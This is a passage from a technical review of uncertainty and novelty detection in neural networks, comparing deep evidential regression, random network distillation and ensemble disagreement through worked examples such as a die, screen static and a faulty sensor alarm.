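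### Two answers from the same data

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) raised a more basic objection in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*. The network has four outputs, but the Student-t distribution has only three properties that can be estimated from readings: its centre, its width and the heaviness of its tails. Some different settings of the outputs therefore give exactly the same distribution, and they cannot be told apart using readings. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable.

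The problem is easy to see with numbers. Fix γ, set α = 3, and compare three settings of ν and β:

| ν | β | Squared width | Degrees of freedom | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.98 | 2/3 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 201 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

All three rows predict the same distribution of readings, so they fit any dataset equally well. The data determine the total variance, which is 1 in every row, but not how it splits between noise and ignorance. With ν = 99 it is almost all noise, and with ν = 0.25 it is mostly ignorance. An alarm set to fire at an epistemic uncertainty of 0.6 would fire only with ν = 0.25.

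The surprisal is the same in every row, so only the penalty differs. For the same prediction error, the penalty is based on 201 units of evidence in the first row, 5 in the second and 3.5 in the third. It is smallest as ν approaches zero, which attributes all the variance to ignorance. This holds for any state in which the prediction is not always exactly right. That includes a die the agent has rolled a million times, because the errors never stop and the loss for each example does not depend on the number of rolls.

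A network that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore classify all noise as epistemic uncertainty, and the noisy state would keep triggering the detector indefinitely. Trained networks don't behave that badly, which is the "unreasonable effectiveness" in the paper's title.

### What the epistemic score actually measures

To find out why, Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic-curve experiment with 50 networks and tracked the four outputs during training. Like Amini and colleagues, they got high epistemic uncertainty outside the range of the training data. But the value of ν depended mainly on the first few passes through the data. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the prediction error, so ν fell fastest where the early predictions were worst. As the errors shrank, the push weakened and ν stayed roughly where it was. By then the likelihood also limited further change, because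 lowering ν worsens the fit unless β falls in step.

The epistemic score therefore largely reflects how quickly the network learned each region. This speed is somewhat related to ignorance, since networks tend to be slow to fit regions with few examples, but it also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and when the engineer stops training. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the scores are not estimates of uncertainty in any standard sense and that only their relative differences are meaningful.

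The aleatoric score was worse. The noise in the cubic data had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the network's estimate peaked at about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution, which the data do determine, was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues propose using that width to measure noise and 1/√ν to measure ignorance.

On the depth task, the original epistemic score was nearly the same as the Student-t width, which picked out the bad predictions. The proposed measure of ignorance, 1/√ν, was less helpful. Much of the published success at measuring ignorance therefore seems to have come from a quantity that one would normally read as noise. Meinert and colleagues also trained a plain variance-predicting network on the same images. With longer training, its predicted standard deviation became a less accurate measure of error but better at separating indoor from outdoor scenes. Kendall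 and Gal had not seen predicted variance rise on unfamiliar depth images, so the effect probably depends on the network and the training.

To explain this, Meinert and colleagues speculate that the predicted width is too large on inputs the network handles badly, and that this excess indicates novelty as long as the real noise is small. That condition may hold for photographs of furnished rooms, but it doesn't hold for a noisy TV.

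### Noise that leaks into the ignorance score

With the original penalty, noise raises the epistemic score, which is the most important concern for an agent near a die. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the absolute error, which averages 1.5 for the die and about 0.08 for the quiet sensor. It therefore pushes the die's ν down about 19 times as hard as the sensor's, however well the network has learned the die.

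Meinert and colleagues demonstrated the leak on artificial data. The correct output was 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike in the middle, and the standard deviation of the noise was ten times as large to the right of the spike as to the left. A good ignorance score would have peaked at the spike, which the network failed to fit, and looked the same on both sides. With the original penalty, the score was lopsided. When they divided the error in the penalty by the predicted spread and replaced the Student-t distribution with a plain bell curve, the score became roughly symmetrical.

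Amini and colleagues had tried a similar correction in a supplementary test, with the noise concentrated in the middle of the training range, and they report that the two uncertainties separated as intended. This is consistent with the die example, where the average error divided by the standard deviation is 0.88 for the die and 0.80 for the quiet sensor, so the penalty affects the two states almost equally.

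Even with the correction, the published epistemic formula still depends on noise, because it divides the aleatoric uncertainty by ν. If the die and the quiet sensor have the same ν and the network gets both variances right, the die's epistemic uncertainty is still 292 times as high. This is statistically reasonable, because the average of 20 die rolls is less certain than the average of 20 quiet readings. But an alarm with one threshold for all states can again mistake random states for unfamiliar ones. Using 1/√ν as the score avoids this, but that measure did less well on depth images.

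### Can any loss teach a network its own ignorance?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the difficulty goes beyond one badly chosen loss. A network can learn a coin's probability of heads from repeated tosses. But there is no true amount of uncertainty about that probability for it to learn, because uncertainty depends on who is asking and what they have already seen. Training data contain outcomes, and an outcome on its own doesn't show how unsure the network should have been.

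An evidential classification network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. If its loss is the average loss over that distribution, with no penalty, the network does best by putting all the weight on a single value. After six heads in ten tosses, it would settle on a probability of heads of exactly 0.6, with no uncertainty about that value.

Adding a penalty for straying from a uniform distribution prevents this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the size of the penalty. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). After 1,000 tosses, the best solution scored 0 with a penalty weight of 0.00001, 4.87 with a weight of 0.1 and 8.19 with a weight of 10. In the runs with larger weights, the uncertainty fell as the tosses accumulated, so the simulation is better evidence that the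 amount of uncertainty is arbitrary than that it never shrinks.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in two of the proofs by Bengs and colleagues and rejected one of the theorems, but their own analysis supports a stronger version of the main complaint. For a wide class of evidential classifiers, they derived the exact distribution that training aims at and showed that it does not depend on the number of training examples. By their formula, a network with a penalty weight of 0.1 ends up exactly as certain about a coin as a person who began with no opinion and then saw ten tosses, whether the training data hold a hundred tosses or a million.

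Experiments by Shen and colleagues match the formula. When they trained image classifiers on more data, accuracy rose but the epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data, changed with the penalty weight.

The theorem doesn't cover Amini and colleagues' regression loss, but a critique by Jürgens and colleagues (2024) does. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, the critique defines a faithful answer as one that matches how widely the model's predictions scatter when it is retrained many times on fresh datasets of the same size. This scatter is the variance term in the decomposition of expected squared error. Jürgens and colleagues show that the loss used in evidential regression has no unique best solution, which generalises the table above. For the other common type of loss, they show that some penalty weights give an answer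 that differs from the scatter.

### What survives as a ranking, and what repairs cost

Evidential scores could still work as novelty detectors. Meinert and colleagues point out that the exact uncertainty value matters much less if a high value only means handing over to a human, and they call such heuristics "highly valuable" for that purpose. Shen and colleagues similarly interpret evidential classifiers as detectors whose total output is higher on familiar inputs than on others. On a standard set of small photographs, the smallest penalty weights gave the best detection of unfamiliar images, although small weights also exaggerate the amount of evidence more.

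Evidential regression has also had practical successes. Soleimany and colleagues used it to choose informative training examples for predicting molecular properties and to guide a search for antibiotics, according to the review *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024). Both tasks depend more on ranking candidates well than on getting the variance right. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues also rated evidential networks the best of four methods against their list of requirements.

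The repair that most directly answers the critics requires training an ensemble, which evidential networks were meant to avoid. Shen and colleagues train several classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network still needs only one run per input, and the spread gives it a meaningful target for its epistemic uncertainty. That uncertainty fell as the training data grew, and the network was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images. These tests used image classification, so they don't show how well the repair would work for a robot's sensor predictions.

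*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a term to the regression loss for examples with high uncertainty, where the original loss gives the network almost no signal to learn from. This should help training, but a network that trains properly can still divide the same total variance between the two uncertainties in many ways. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) replaces the evidential output with one that can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them. The width of the resulting range of probabilities measures ignorance. This too is mainly a method for classification.

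### Setting an alarm on an evidential score

The epistemic score from the original method is best treated as a ranking. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the variance of the mean is 0.5. The formula doesn't give a threshold either, so one has to be set from scores collected during normal operation. Multiplying every score by ten then wouldn't change what the detector flags, because the threshold would rise tenfold too.

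The calibration applies only to one trained network. A different λ, a different random start or a longer training run can change ν, and therefore the scores and possibly their order, so each retrained network needs a new threshold. No threshold can correct a wrong order, such as the die scoring higher than an unseen state. To check the order, the engineer has to compare scores from known noisy states with scores from states deliberately left out of training.

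The data do determine the width of the Student-t distribution, so the alarm can also divide each prediction error by that width, much as it can with a variance-predicting network. In the changed state, where the epistemic score stays low, this second check would fire.

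## Random network distillation

Variance-predicting and evidential networks both try to estimate how much of a prediction error comes from noise. In 2018, Burda and colleagues proposed choosing a prediction target without noise instead. In their method, random network distillation (RND), one network predicts what a second network, with fixed random weights, will output for the observation that has just arrived, rather than predicting the next observation. A frame of static can't be predicted before it appears, but the fixed network always turns the same frame into the same list of numbers.

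Random network distillation relies on the tendency of trained networks to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training examples. This tendency appears in almost any prediction task, so the prediction targets can be the arbitrary outputs of a random network.

### Two networks and a squared difference

The designer builds the first network, called the target, gives it random weights and never trains it. For each observation x, it outputs a list of k numbers, g(x). The second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and outputs its own k numbers, u(x). Training on the agent's observations adjusts the predictor to reduce

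score(x) = |u(x) − g(x)|²,

the squared difference summed over the k numbers. The same quantity serves as the novelty score. It requires only the current observation, so an agent can compute it before choosing an action.

A good enough predictor would copy the target perfectly and give every input a score of zero, including inputs it had never received. Burda and colleagues tested whether this happens using images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varied the proportions, and measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error was high when the training set contained few examples of that digit and fell as the number grew, so ordinary training evidently did not find the perfect copy.

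The inputs need to be normalized because the target never trains and so cannot adjust to their scale. If they vary only slightly, its output may hardly vary at all. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from each input, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They initialize these statistics by letting the agent act at random for a short time. They also divide the novelty reward by a running standard deviation of the accumulated rewards, since the raw errors differ greatly between games and shrink during training. An alarm doesn't need this second step, because its threshold is already set from normal scores, and a running estimate could gradually adapt to a fault.

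### Which errors the design removes

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error, and RND removes two of them: randomness in the target, and a predictor that lacks information or capacity. The target's output depends only on the observation, so it contains no randomness. The predictor receives the same observation, and the designer can make it large enough to represent the target exactly.

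The remaining sources of prediction error are a lack of examples, which the score should measure, and imperfect training. If training stalls, a familiar state can keep a high score.

Burda and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters by building a second agent that differed from RND only in its prediction task. Its predictor received the current observation and action and had to predict the target network's output on the *next* observation. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent's final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no exploration reward. It settled into moving back and forth between two rooms because the game's sticky actions made each crossing unpredictable. But the two methods performed about equally well in three of the six games, so removing noise from the prediction task seems to help mainly where an agent can exploit that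 noise.

The prediction target doesn't have to come from a random network. In one experiment, the agent was rewarded for the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses the current observation and then reconstructs it. The input fully determines the correct output in this task. The agent did better than one without an exploration reward, but worse than one with RND.

The score also remains somewhat raised for events that are rare but not new. In one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, even though the agent had already experienced some of these kinds of events several times. Agents that had collected all the rewards they could reliably get often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states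 are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. High scores near danger would be useful in an alarm, but a harmless event that is just as rare would probably score as high.

### A die and a screen of static

A die is easy for RND because the predictor only has to learn six fixed answers, one per face, even though the next face is unpredictable. The agent needs 14.7 rolls on average to see all six faces, and after 30 rolls the chance that one is still missing is about 2.5%. Further rolls train the predictor on the same six inputs, so the score can fall towards zero. By contrast, a forward model's squared error on the same rolls never averages less than 2.92.

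The quiet sensor is also easy for the predictor. Its readings rarely repeat exactly, but they are so close together that a predictor trained on some of them will do well on the rest.

Static is harder because practically every frame is new. A screen of 200 pixels, each black or white at random, has 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) possible images. New frames don't closely resemble old ones either. Two frames differ in 100 pixels on average, and even the closest of a million earlier frames typically differs from a new one in about 66. So the score can fall only if the predictor learns something about the target that holds for static in general.

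How much the predictor can learn depends on the target. If the target only multiplied each of the 200 pixels by a random weight and added the results to a constant, each output would depend on 201 numbers. A few hundred frames would determine them, and the score would drop to zero on all static, including frames the agent had never seen. But real targets also respond to combinations of pixels. There are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, and each can have its own effect on the output. In theory, a very wide predictor needs roughly as many frames as there are effects to learn. The score on static should therefore drop fairly early, as the predictor learns the effects of single pixels, and then fall much more slowly.

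In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) used 200 pixels of static and found that random network distillation (RND) trapped an agent in the static when RND's input was the screen, but not when it was the agent's position. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' results with random photographs are consistent with this.

Most real noise lies between the die and the static. Two dice have 36 combinations, and an agent needs about 150 throws on average to see them all, while ten dice have about 60 million combinations.

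### The adversarial-surprise test

A room full of flashing lights is a more realistic case of this kind. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) used such rooms to compare exploration methods. Each grid world had four rooms, some empty and dark and others with lights that changed colour at random. The agent saw a five-by-five window of squares and received only intrinsic reward. Episodes lasted 128 steps, and the measure of exploration was the number of rooms each agent visited, both within an episode and over all of training.

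Fickinger and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Surprise, trains two policies that take turns controlling the same agent. The first earns reward by leading the agent into situations that will surprise the second, and the second earns reward by returning it to predictable ones. This agent eventually visited all four rooms. The RND agent learned more slowly and explored less thoroughly, which they attribute to the lights. In a similar world with a switch that stopped the lights from changing, the RND agent never learned to press it. It also did poorly in the video game Doom. In a scenario where the agent moves left and right while avoiding fire, it had reached neither edge of the map after 1,000 training steps, while the Adversarial Surprise agent had covered every position.

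The comparison is not entirely neutral, because RND was one of the rivals that Fickinger and colleagues meant their method to beat, and they compared only the best three of six random starts for each agent. They also measured where the agents went, which is only indirect evidence of how highly RND scored the lights. Still, we would expect this result if the lights produced too many patterns for the predictor to learn.

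The paper also gives a theoretical explanation, which treats an RND agent as one that tries to maximize the entropy, or variety, of its observations. Such an agent divides its time among states in proportion to eʰ, where h is the entropy of the observations in a state, calculated with natural logarithms. If a state has n equally likely observations, eʰ is n. In a world with a die in one room and three other rooms that always look the same, the agent would spend two thirds of its time with the die. If 200 pixels of static replaced the die, it would spend almost all its time there.

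This formula overstates the problem the die poses for an alarm. It describes how an explorer would divide its time, but an alarm depends on how high the score is, and the die's score keeps falling towards zero for as long as the agent stays.

### What the score says about ignorance

A score that falls with familiarity is useful, but it may not strictly measure uncertainty. Burda and colleagues suggested an interpretation based on earlier work on ensembles. Suppose an ensemble must predict a quantity that is always zero. Each member adds a fixed random network to a trainable one, which learns to cancel the random one on the training data. The members' outputs are then close to zero near that data, but they differ elsewhere because the random parts remain.

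Learning to cancel a random network is the same task as learning to imitate it, apart from the sign. Each of RND's k outputs therefore acts as one member of the ensemble, and the score estimates how much the members' predictions vary. On this reading, RND measures uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere. The idea is that the same gaps in the data would also make a network's predictions of other functions uncertain.

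Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks, where training has a simple effect. Let e₀(x) be the difference between predictor and target on x before any training. After training on a single observation a, the difference on x becomes

e(x) = e₀(x) − r · e₀(a),

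where r measures how strongly training on a changes the output on x. If x is almost identical to a, then r is close to 1, the two starting errors are nearly equal, and almost nothing is left. If training on a has no effect on x, then r is 0 and the whole starting error remains. With more observations, training removes whatever part of the starting error the network can extrapolate from them.

The same subtraction happens in an ordinary network trained to predict real sensor readings. Its random starting weights leave a similar remainder wherever there were no training data, so networks with different starting weights disagree there. Zanger and colleagues show that the variance of their predictions equals half the average squared RND error. The factor of two arises because RND starts with two random networks, the target and the predictor, instead of one. A threshold set from normal scores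 would already include this factor.

The result also suggests how many outputs an RND detector needs. In the limit, half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. The standard deviation of this halved error across random initializations is about √(2/K) of its mean, which is 71% with four outputs and 12.5% with 128. Extra outputs take very little computation compared with training 129 networks. Practical networks share their hidden layers between outputs, though, so the outputs are probably less independent than in the theory.

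The formula for the ensemble's variance uses only the inputs, not the sensor readings that the ensemble learns to predict. If RND receives the agent's location and the agent has spent 100 steps at the die and 100 at the quiet sensor, RND can score the two places as equally familiar. Its score therefore suits an alarm better than the evidential network's epistemic score, which is much higher for the die even when the network has learned both states equally well.

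Zanger and colleagues also construct a special target that makes the error a random draw from the exact uncertainty of a Bayesian network, again at infinite width. Neither result necessarily holds for practical detectors. Infinitely wide networks do not learn new features as ordinary networks do, and the proofs assume a fixed dataset and training on all of it at once in very small steps. In the paper's numerical check, RND and ensembles agreed more closely as the networks widened, but the check used only ten training points with three inputs each. The fixed-dataset assumption is less of a problem for an alarm than for an explorer, as long as the engineer stops training the predictor before deployment.

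### Scoring the four states

In the running example, the scores depend on whether the two networks receive only the sensor reading or also the agent's location. The table compares the two cases.

| State | Reading only | Reading and location |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | near zero | near zero |
| Noisy | near zero once the agent has seen every face | near zero once the agent has seen every face |
| Unseen | high only if the reading is unfamiliar | probably high |
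| Changed | near zero, because the die also shows ones | raised, but by an uncertain amount |

Given only the sensor reading, RND misses the fault completely because the faulty sensor reads 1, which the agent has already seen on about a sixth of its die rolls. For the same reason, RND misses an unseen state in which the sensor reads 0 or 3.

Adding the location to the input helps because the agent has never seen a reading of 1 in the quiet state. But the predictor has trained on that location with other readings, and on that reading in other locations. If the target's output were the sum of one term for the location and one for the reading, the predictor would already have learned both, and the score would be near zero. Only the part of the output that depends on the combination of location and reading can raise the score.

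The die also makes the fault harder to detect because its rolls increase the standard deviation used to normalise the inputs. The quiet readings alone have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a faulty reading of 1 lies ten standard deviations from their average and is clipped to 5. With 900 quiet steps and 100 rolls in the data, the standard deviation rises to 1.18, and the normalised faulty reading is only 0.84 away from an ordinary quiet one. Normalising each location with its own average and standard deviation would avoid this, at least where the engineer knows which locations to separate.

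A larger gap is that RND scores each observation separately, without comparing it to the previous one. Suppose a fault reverses a robot's steering, so that it turns right when its policy chooses left. While the robot stays in familiar surroundings, every camera image looks normal and the RND score stays low, but a forward model would have a large prediction error on the first turn.

An engineer could give both networks two successive observations and the action between them, which would make the reversed turn an unfamiliar input. The predictor would then have more combinations to learn. One die would produce 36 pairs of faces instead of six single faces, which is manageable, but three dice would produce 46,656 pairs of throws instead of 216 single throws.

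## Disagreement among an ensemble of models

Random network distillation keeps noise out of its score by predicting the outputs of a random network instead of real sensor readings. An ensemble method trains several models to predict the real next observation, and its score is the spread of their predictions, known as ensemble disagreement. Where data are plentiful, all the models learn the same average, so they agree even if the outcome is random. Where data are scarce, the predictions usually differ because the data don't determine them.

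Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. A single model's error gives only the total, but the spread of several models' predictions estimates the variance alone. This disagreement score compares the predictions with one another and not with a new reading, so noise in that reading cannot raise it. Bias cannot raise it either, because the disagreement is zero when all the models make the same mistake.

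### Two ways to split the uncertainty

If each model outputs a variance as well as a mean, the ensemble can also estimate the noise. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives two formulas for separating noise from disagreement. The paper uses Bayesian neural networks, which assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights. The models in an ensemble can take the place of a few samples from that distribution.

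The first formula is the law of total variance. Suppose each model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², and let M be the average of the means. Pick a model at random and draw a reading y from its prediction. Then

y − M = (y − μ) + (μ − M).

Square both sides and take the average. The cross-product vanishes because y − μ averages to zero whichever model supplied the reading. What is left is

total variance = average of σ² + variance of μ.

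The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

The second formula uses entropy. Average the models' predictions into a single distribution, take its entropy, and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is the average number of bits one outcome would reveal about which model is right.

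Two ensembles of six models, each predicting a die, show what the formulas separate.

| | Every model gives each face a probability of 1/6 | Each model is certain of a different face |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Average of the variances | 2.92 | 0 |
| Variance of the means | 0 | 2.92 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Average entropy | 2.58 bits | 0 |
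| Mutual information | 0 | 2.58 bits |

The average prediction is the same in both columns, so a detector that used only the average could not tell a familiar die from complete ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles of classifiers, relies on the same contrast.

The two formulas give the same result for the die but can give different results in other cases. Suppose one model predicts a 3 or a 4 with equal odds, and another predicts a 1 or a 6 with equal odds. Both means are 3.5, so the variance formula gives zero disagreement. The mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two models, because any outcome would show which model is right. Comparing only the means therefore misses disagreements about the noise.

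Comparing whole distributions also accounts for how much noise hides the difference between the models' predictions. If two models predict bell curves centred on 0 and 1, the variance of their means is 0.25 however wide the curves are. The mutual information, however, falls from close to 1 bit when the standard deviation is 0.1 and the curves hardly overlap, to about 0.002 bits when it is 10 and they nearly coincide. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about which past experiences an agent should train on. If two averages are equally uncertain, a new sample from the less noisy source provides more information, so they divide the epistemic uncertainty by the aleatoric.

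In one test, Depeweg and colleagues trained a network on 750 points in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic part of the uncertainty was highest in the gaps between the clusters, while the total uncertainty did not identify the gaps. They then used each measure to choose new training examples. Choosing by the epistemic part gave better predictions than choosing by the total on two of three problems, and about equally good predictions on the third. However, the split was accurate only with some methods of approximating the Bayesian network.

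### How many visits it takes to silence the die

Suppose each model is a table of average readings, one per state, and computes each average from its own n independent readings. The expected disagreement is then σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the readings. For the die, that is 0.29 after 10 visits and 0.029 after 100. With a threshold of 0.05, the die stops setting off the alarm after 59 visits. The quiet state never sets it off, because its expected disagreement is 0.01 after the first visit.

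Random states that the agent has rarely visited therefore still cause false alarms. If the training data include only 20 rolls, the die scores 0.15, three times the threshold. An exploring agent would soon collect more rolls, but a deployed alarm usually keeps its models fixed, so it would keep firing at this die. A low-noise state with 20 visits scores only 0.0005, so disagreement has the same bias against noisy states as the evidential network's epistemic score.

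The measured spread of a small ensemble also depends on luck. With five models, its standard deviation is about 71% of its average. After 100 visits to the die, roughly one ensemble in seven would still score above 0.05. After 200 visits, fewer than one in a hundred would. Because the models are fixed, an ensemble that scores above 0.05 would fire at every encounter with the die.

Mutual information removes the dependence on the noise level. A bell curve with variance v has an entropy of ½ log(2πe·v). If each model predicts the correct variance σ² and the means scatter with variance σ²/n, the average prediction has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), and the difference between the entropies is

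½ log(1 + 1/n).

The noise cancels out, so after 10 visits the score is about 0.07 bits for both the die and the quiet sensor (treating the die's noise as a bell curve). The noise cancels only if the models estimate it correctly, which is difficult with few readings.

Models in a real ensemble rarely have separate data. Instead, each is often trained on a random resample of the same data, a method called the bootstrap. The averages of these resamples have a variance of roughly σ²/n, so the calculation still holds approximately unless there are very few readings. For example, if a die has been rolled once and landed on six, every table that includes the roll stores a six, so those tables agree perfectly even though one roll gives almost no information about the die.

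Without resampling, the models differ mainly in their random starting weights, and each roll shifts all their predictions in the same direction. The noise then affects their disagreement much less, and in Zanger and colleagues' theory of infinitely wide networks it has no effect.

### Exploring by disagreement

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) replaces the prediction error in Pathak's earlier curiosity method with disagreement among models. The idea comes from query by committee, a 1992 method that selects examples for labeling where several classifiers disagree most. The agent has five forward models, each with its own starting weights and bootstrap resample. Its intrinsic reward is the variance of their five predictions.

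Using the variance of the models' prediction errors instead worked much worse. If the sensor reads 0 and two models predict 1 and −1, their squared errors are identical although the predictions are far apart.

In a handwritten-digit test similar to Mavor-Parker and colleagues', disagreement fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs, while prediction error stayed higher for the random pairs. In Burda and colleagues' simulated maze, disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, and disagreement did better with it. Disagreement also beat the earlier methods on Atari games with sticky actions.

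These results are hard to reconcile with Mavor-Parker and colleagues' later finding that televisions in two video games trapped an agent rewarded for disagreement. The conflict may arise because the σ²/n calculation assumes the agent keeps returning to the same input. A forward model's input includes the current picture, so nearly every input is new if the television rarely repeats a picture. The models then agree only if they have all learned to ignore the screen.

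Pathak and colleagues also trained a real robot arm using disagreement as the reward. With objects it had not encountered in training, the arm made contact on about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. This comparison is weak evidence about noise, because the arm also had another advantage. Disagreement doesn't depend on the next observation, so the researchers could calculate directly how changing an action would change the reward, while the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.

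Measuring disagreement doesn't require observing the outcome, so the agent in *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018), MAX, can use it to plan ahead. MAX simulates possible sequences of actions and carries out the one that should lead to the most disagreement. It compares the models' full predictive distributions, using mutual information for discrete outcomes. Mutual information has no simple formula for continuous outcomes, so there MAX uses a close relative, the Jensen-Rényi divergence. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this divergence in a safety filter for robots.

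In a chain of 50 states where the left and right actions were swapped in about half the states, MAX tried every possible move within about 15 episodes. Two rival methods had tried 40% of the moves after 60 episodes. Shyam and colleagues then made the leftmost state random, so that any action there was equally likely to leave the agent in place or move it one step right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The three models had learned slightly different probabilities for the random state. Because that state was next to the agent's starting point, this disagreement outweighed the weaker signal from unexplored states farther away.

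The chain experiment used random starting weights without a bootstrap, and noise evidently still affected how much these finite networks disagreed. Comparing full distributions did not remove the noise either, which fits the ½ log(1 + 1/n) formula. The score starts above zero and falls with visits.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, accept that methods based on uncertainty eventually escape a noisy television, but criticise how much data and computation they need first. They were promoting a rival method based on learning progress, but the 59 visits needed to learn the die support their complaint about data. Before an alarm goes into service, it has to learn about every random state it will meet.

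### When the models agree and are wrong

Missing an unseen state is a greater danger than raising a false alarm near a die. Ensemble members usually share an architecture, a training method and most of their data, so they may extrapolate in the same way. If most sensors in the training data read close to 0, all five models may predict 0 for a sensor that reads 2 in a new state. The disagreement is then almost zero, so the detector raises no alarm. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that experiments are needed to check whether disagreement is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

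One such check involved world models, networks that predict future observations in a compressed form. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five models ranked their prediction errors. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy performing its task, but almost zero (0.027) when the actions were random. Disagreement was thus least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where it is most needed. Combining it with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

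*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that make predictions about linked points, such as road sensors. The ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, a problem the paper calls epistemic collapse. They kept agreeing on shifted data, where their errors grew. Part of the cause may be specific to these networks, which smooth information across neighbouring points. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) also found collapse in networks that label the parts of an image, but it was less severe for ensembles than for other methods.

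*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty became less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar data grew. This uncertainty concerns the correct label, and a large dataset can leave little doubt about the model's weights, and so about its predictions, even for inputs unlike anything in the data. Training on more data may therefore end an ensemble's disagreement about an unseen state as well as about a die roll.

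*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an extreme example with two coins. The first is fair, and every training toss uses it. The second always lands the same way up, but the training data don't indicate which way. The best prediction for the second coin is therefore 50% heads. If every model learns that answer, the models agree completely, even though a single toss of the second coin would show which way it lands. The paper's proof applies to models trained across many such problems. In a simulation, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

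The same paper derives a different result for models that fit one fixed dataset exactly. Their disagreement on a new input equals α² times the squared size of the part of the input that the training data do not cover, where α is the scale of the random starting weights. This is still a useful measure of novelty, because it is zero on inputs that the data cover fully. But its size is partly arbitrary, because halving α divides the unseen state's score by four. If α is too small, the unseen state can score below a die with 20 visits, and then no threshold can separate them correctly.

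### Keeping the models apart

Random prior functions force the models to differ where they have no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that in a world where the agent has received no rewards, a bootstrap ensemble may simply learn to predict zero everywhere. Their remedy adds a fixed random network pₖ to each trainable network fₖ:

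prediction of model k = fₖ(x) + pₖ(x).

Burda and colleagues interpret random network distillation as the same construction with a correct answer of zero. Each fₖ therefore learns to output −pₖ, and the models still disagree wherever fₖ hasn't learned to cancel pₖ. If pₖ has a variance of 1 across the ensemble in the unseen state and every fₖ outputs 0 there, the disagreement is 1, well above the threshold of 0.05. But fₖ can also cancel pₖ outside the training data, so a new state that resembles a familiar one may still score low.

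For linear models with bell-curve noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the correct Bayesian distribution. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested those by experiment. In one test, the agent moved down a grid of N rows, and only one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences of left and right moves earned the reward. They used grids of up to 60 rows and ensembles of 20 networks, and only the version with random priors succeeded on the large grids. Larger ensembles did better, but the gains soon levelled off.

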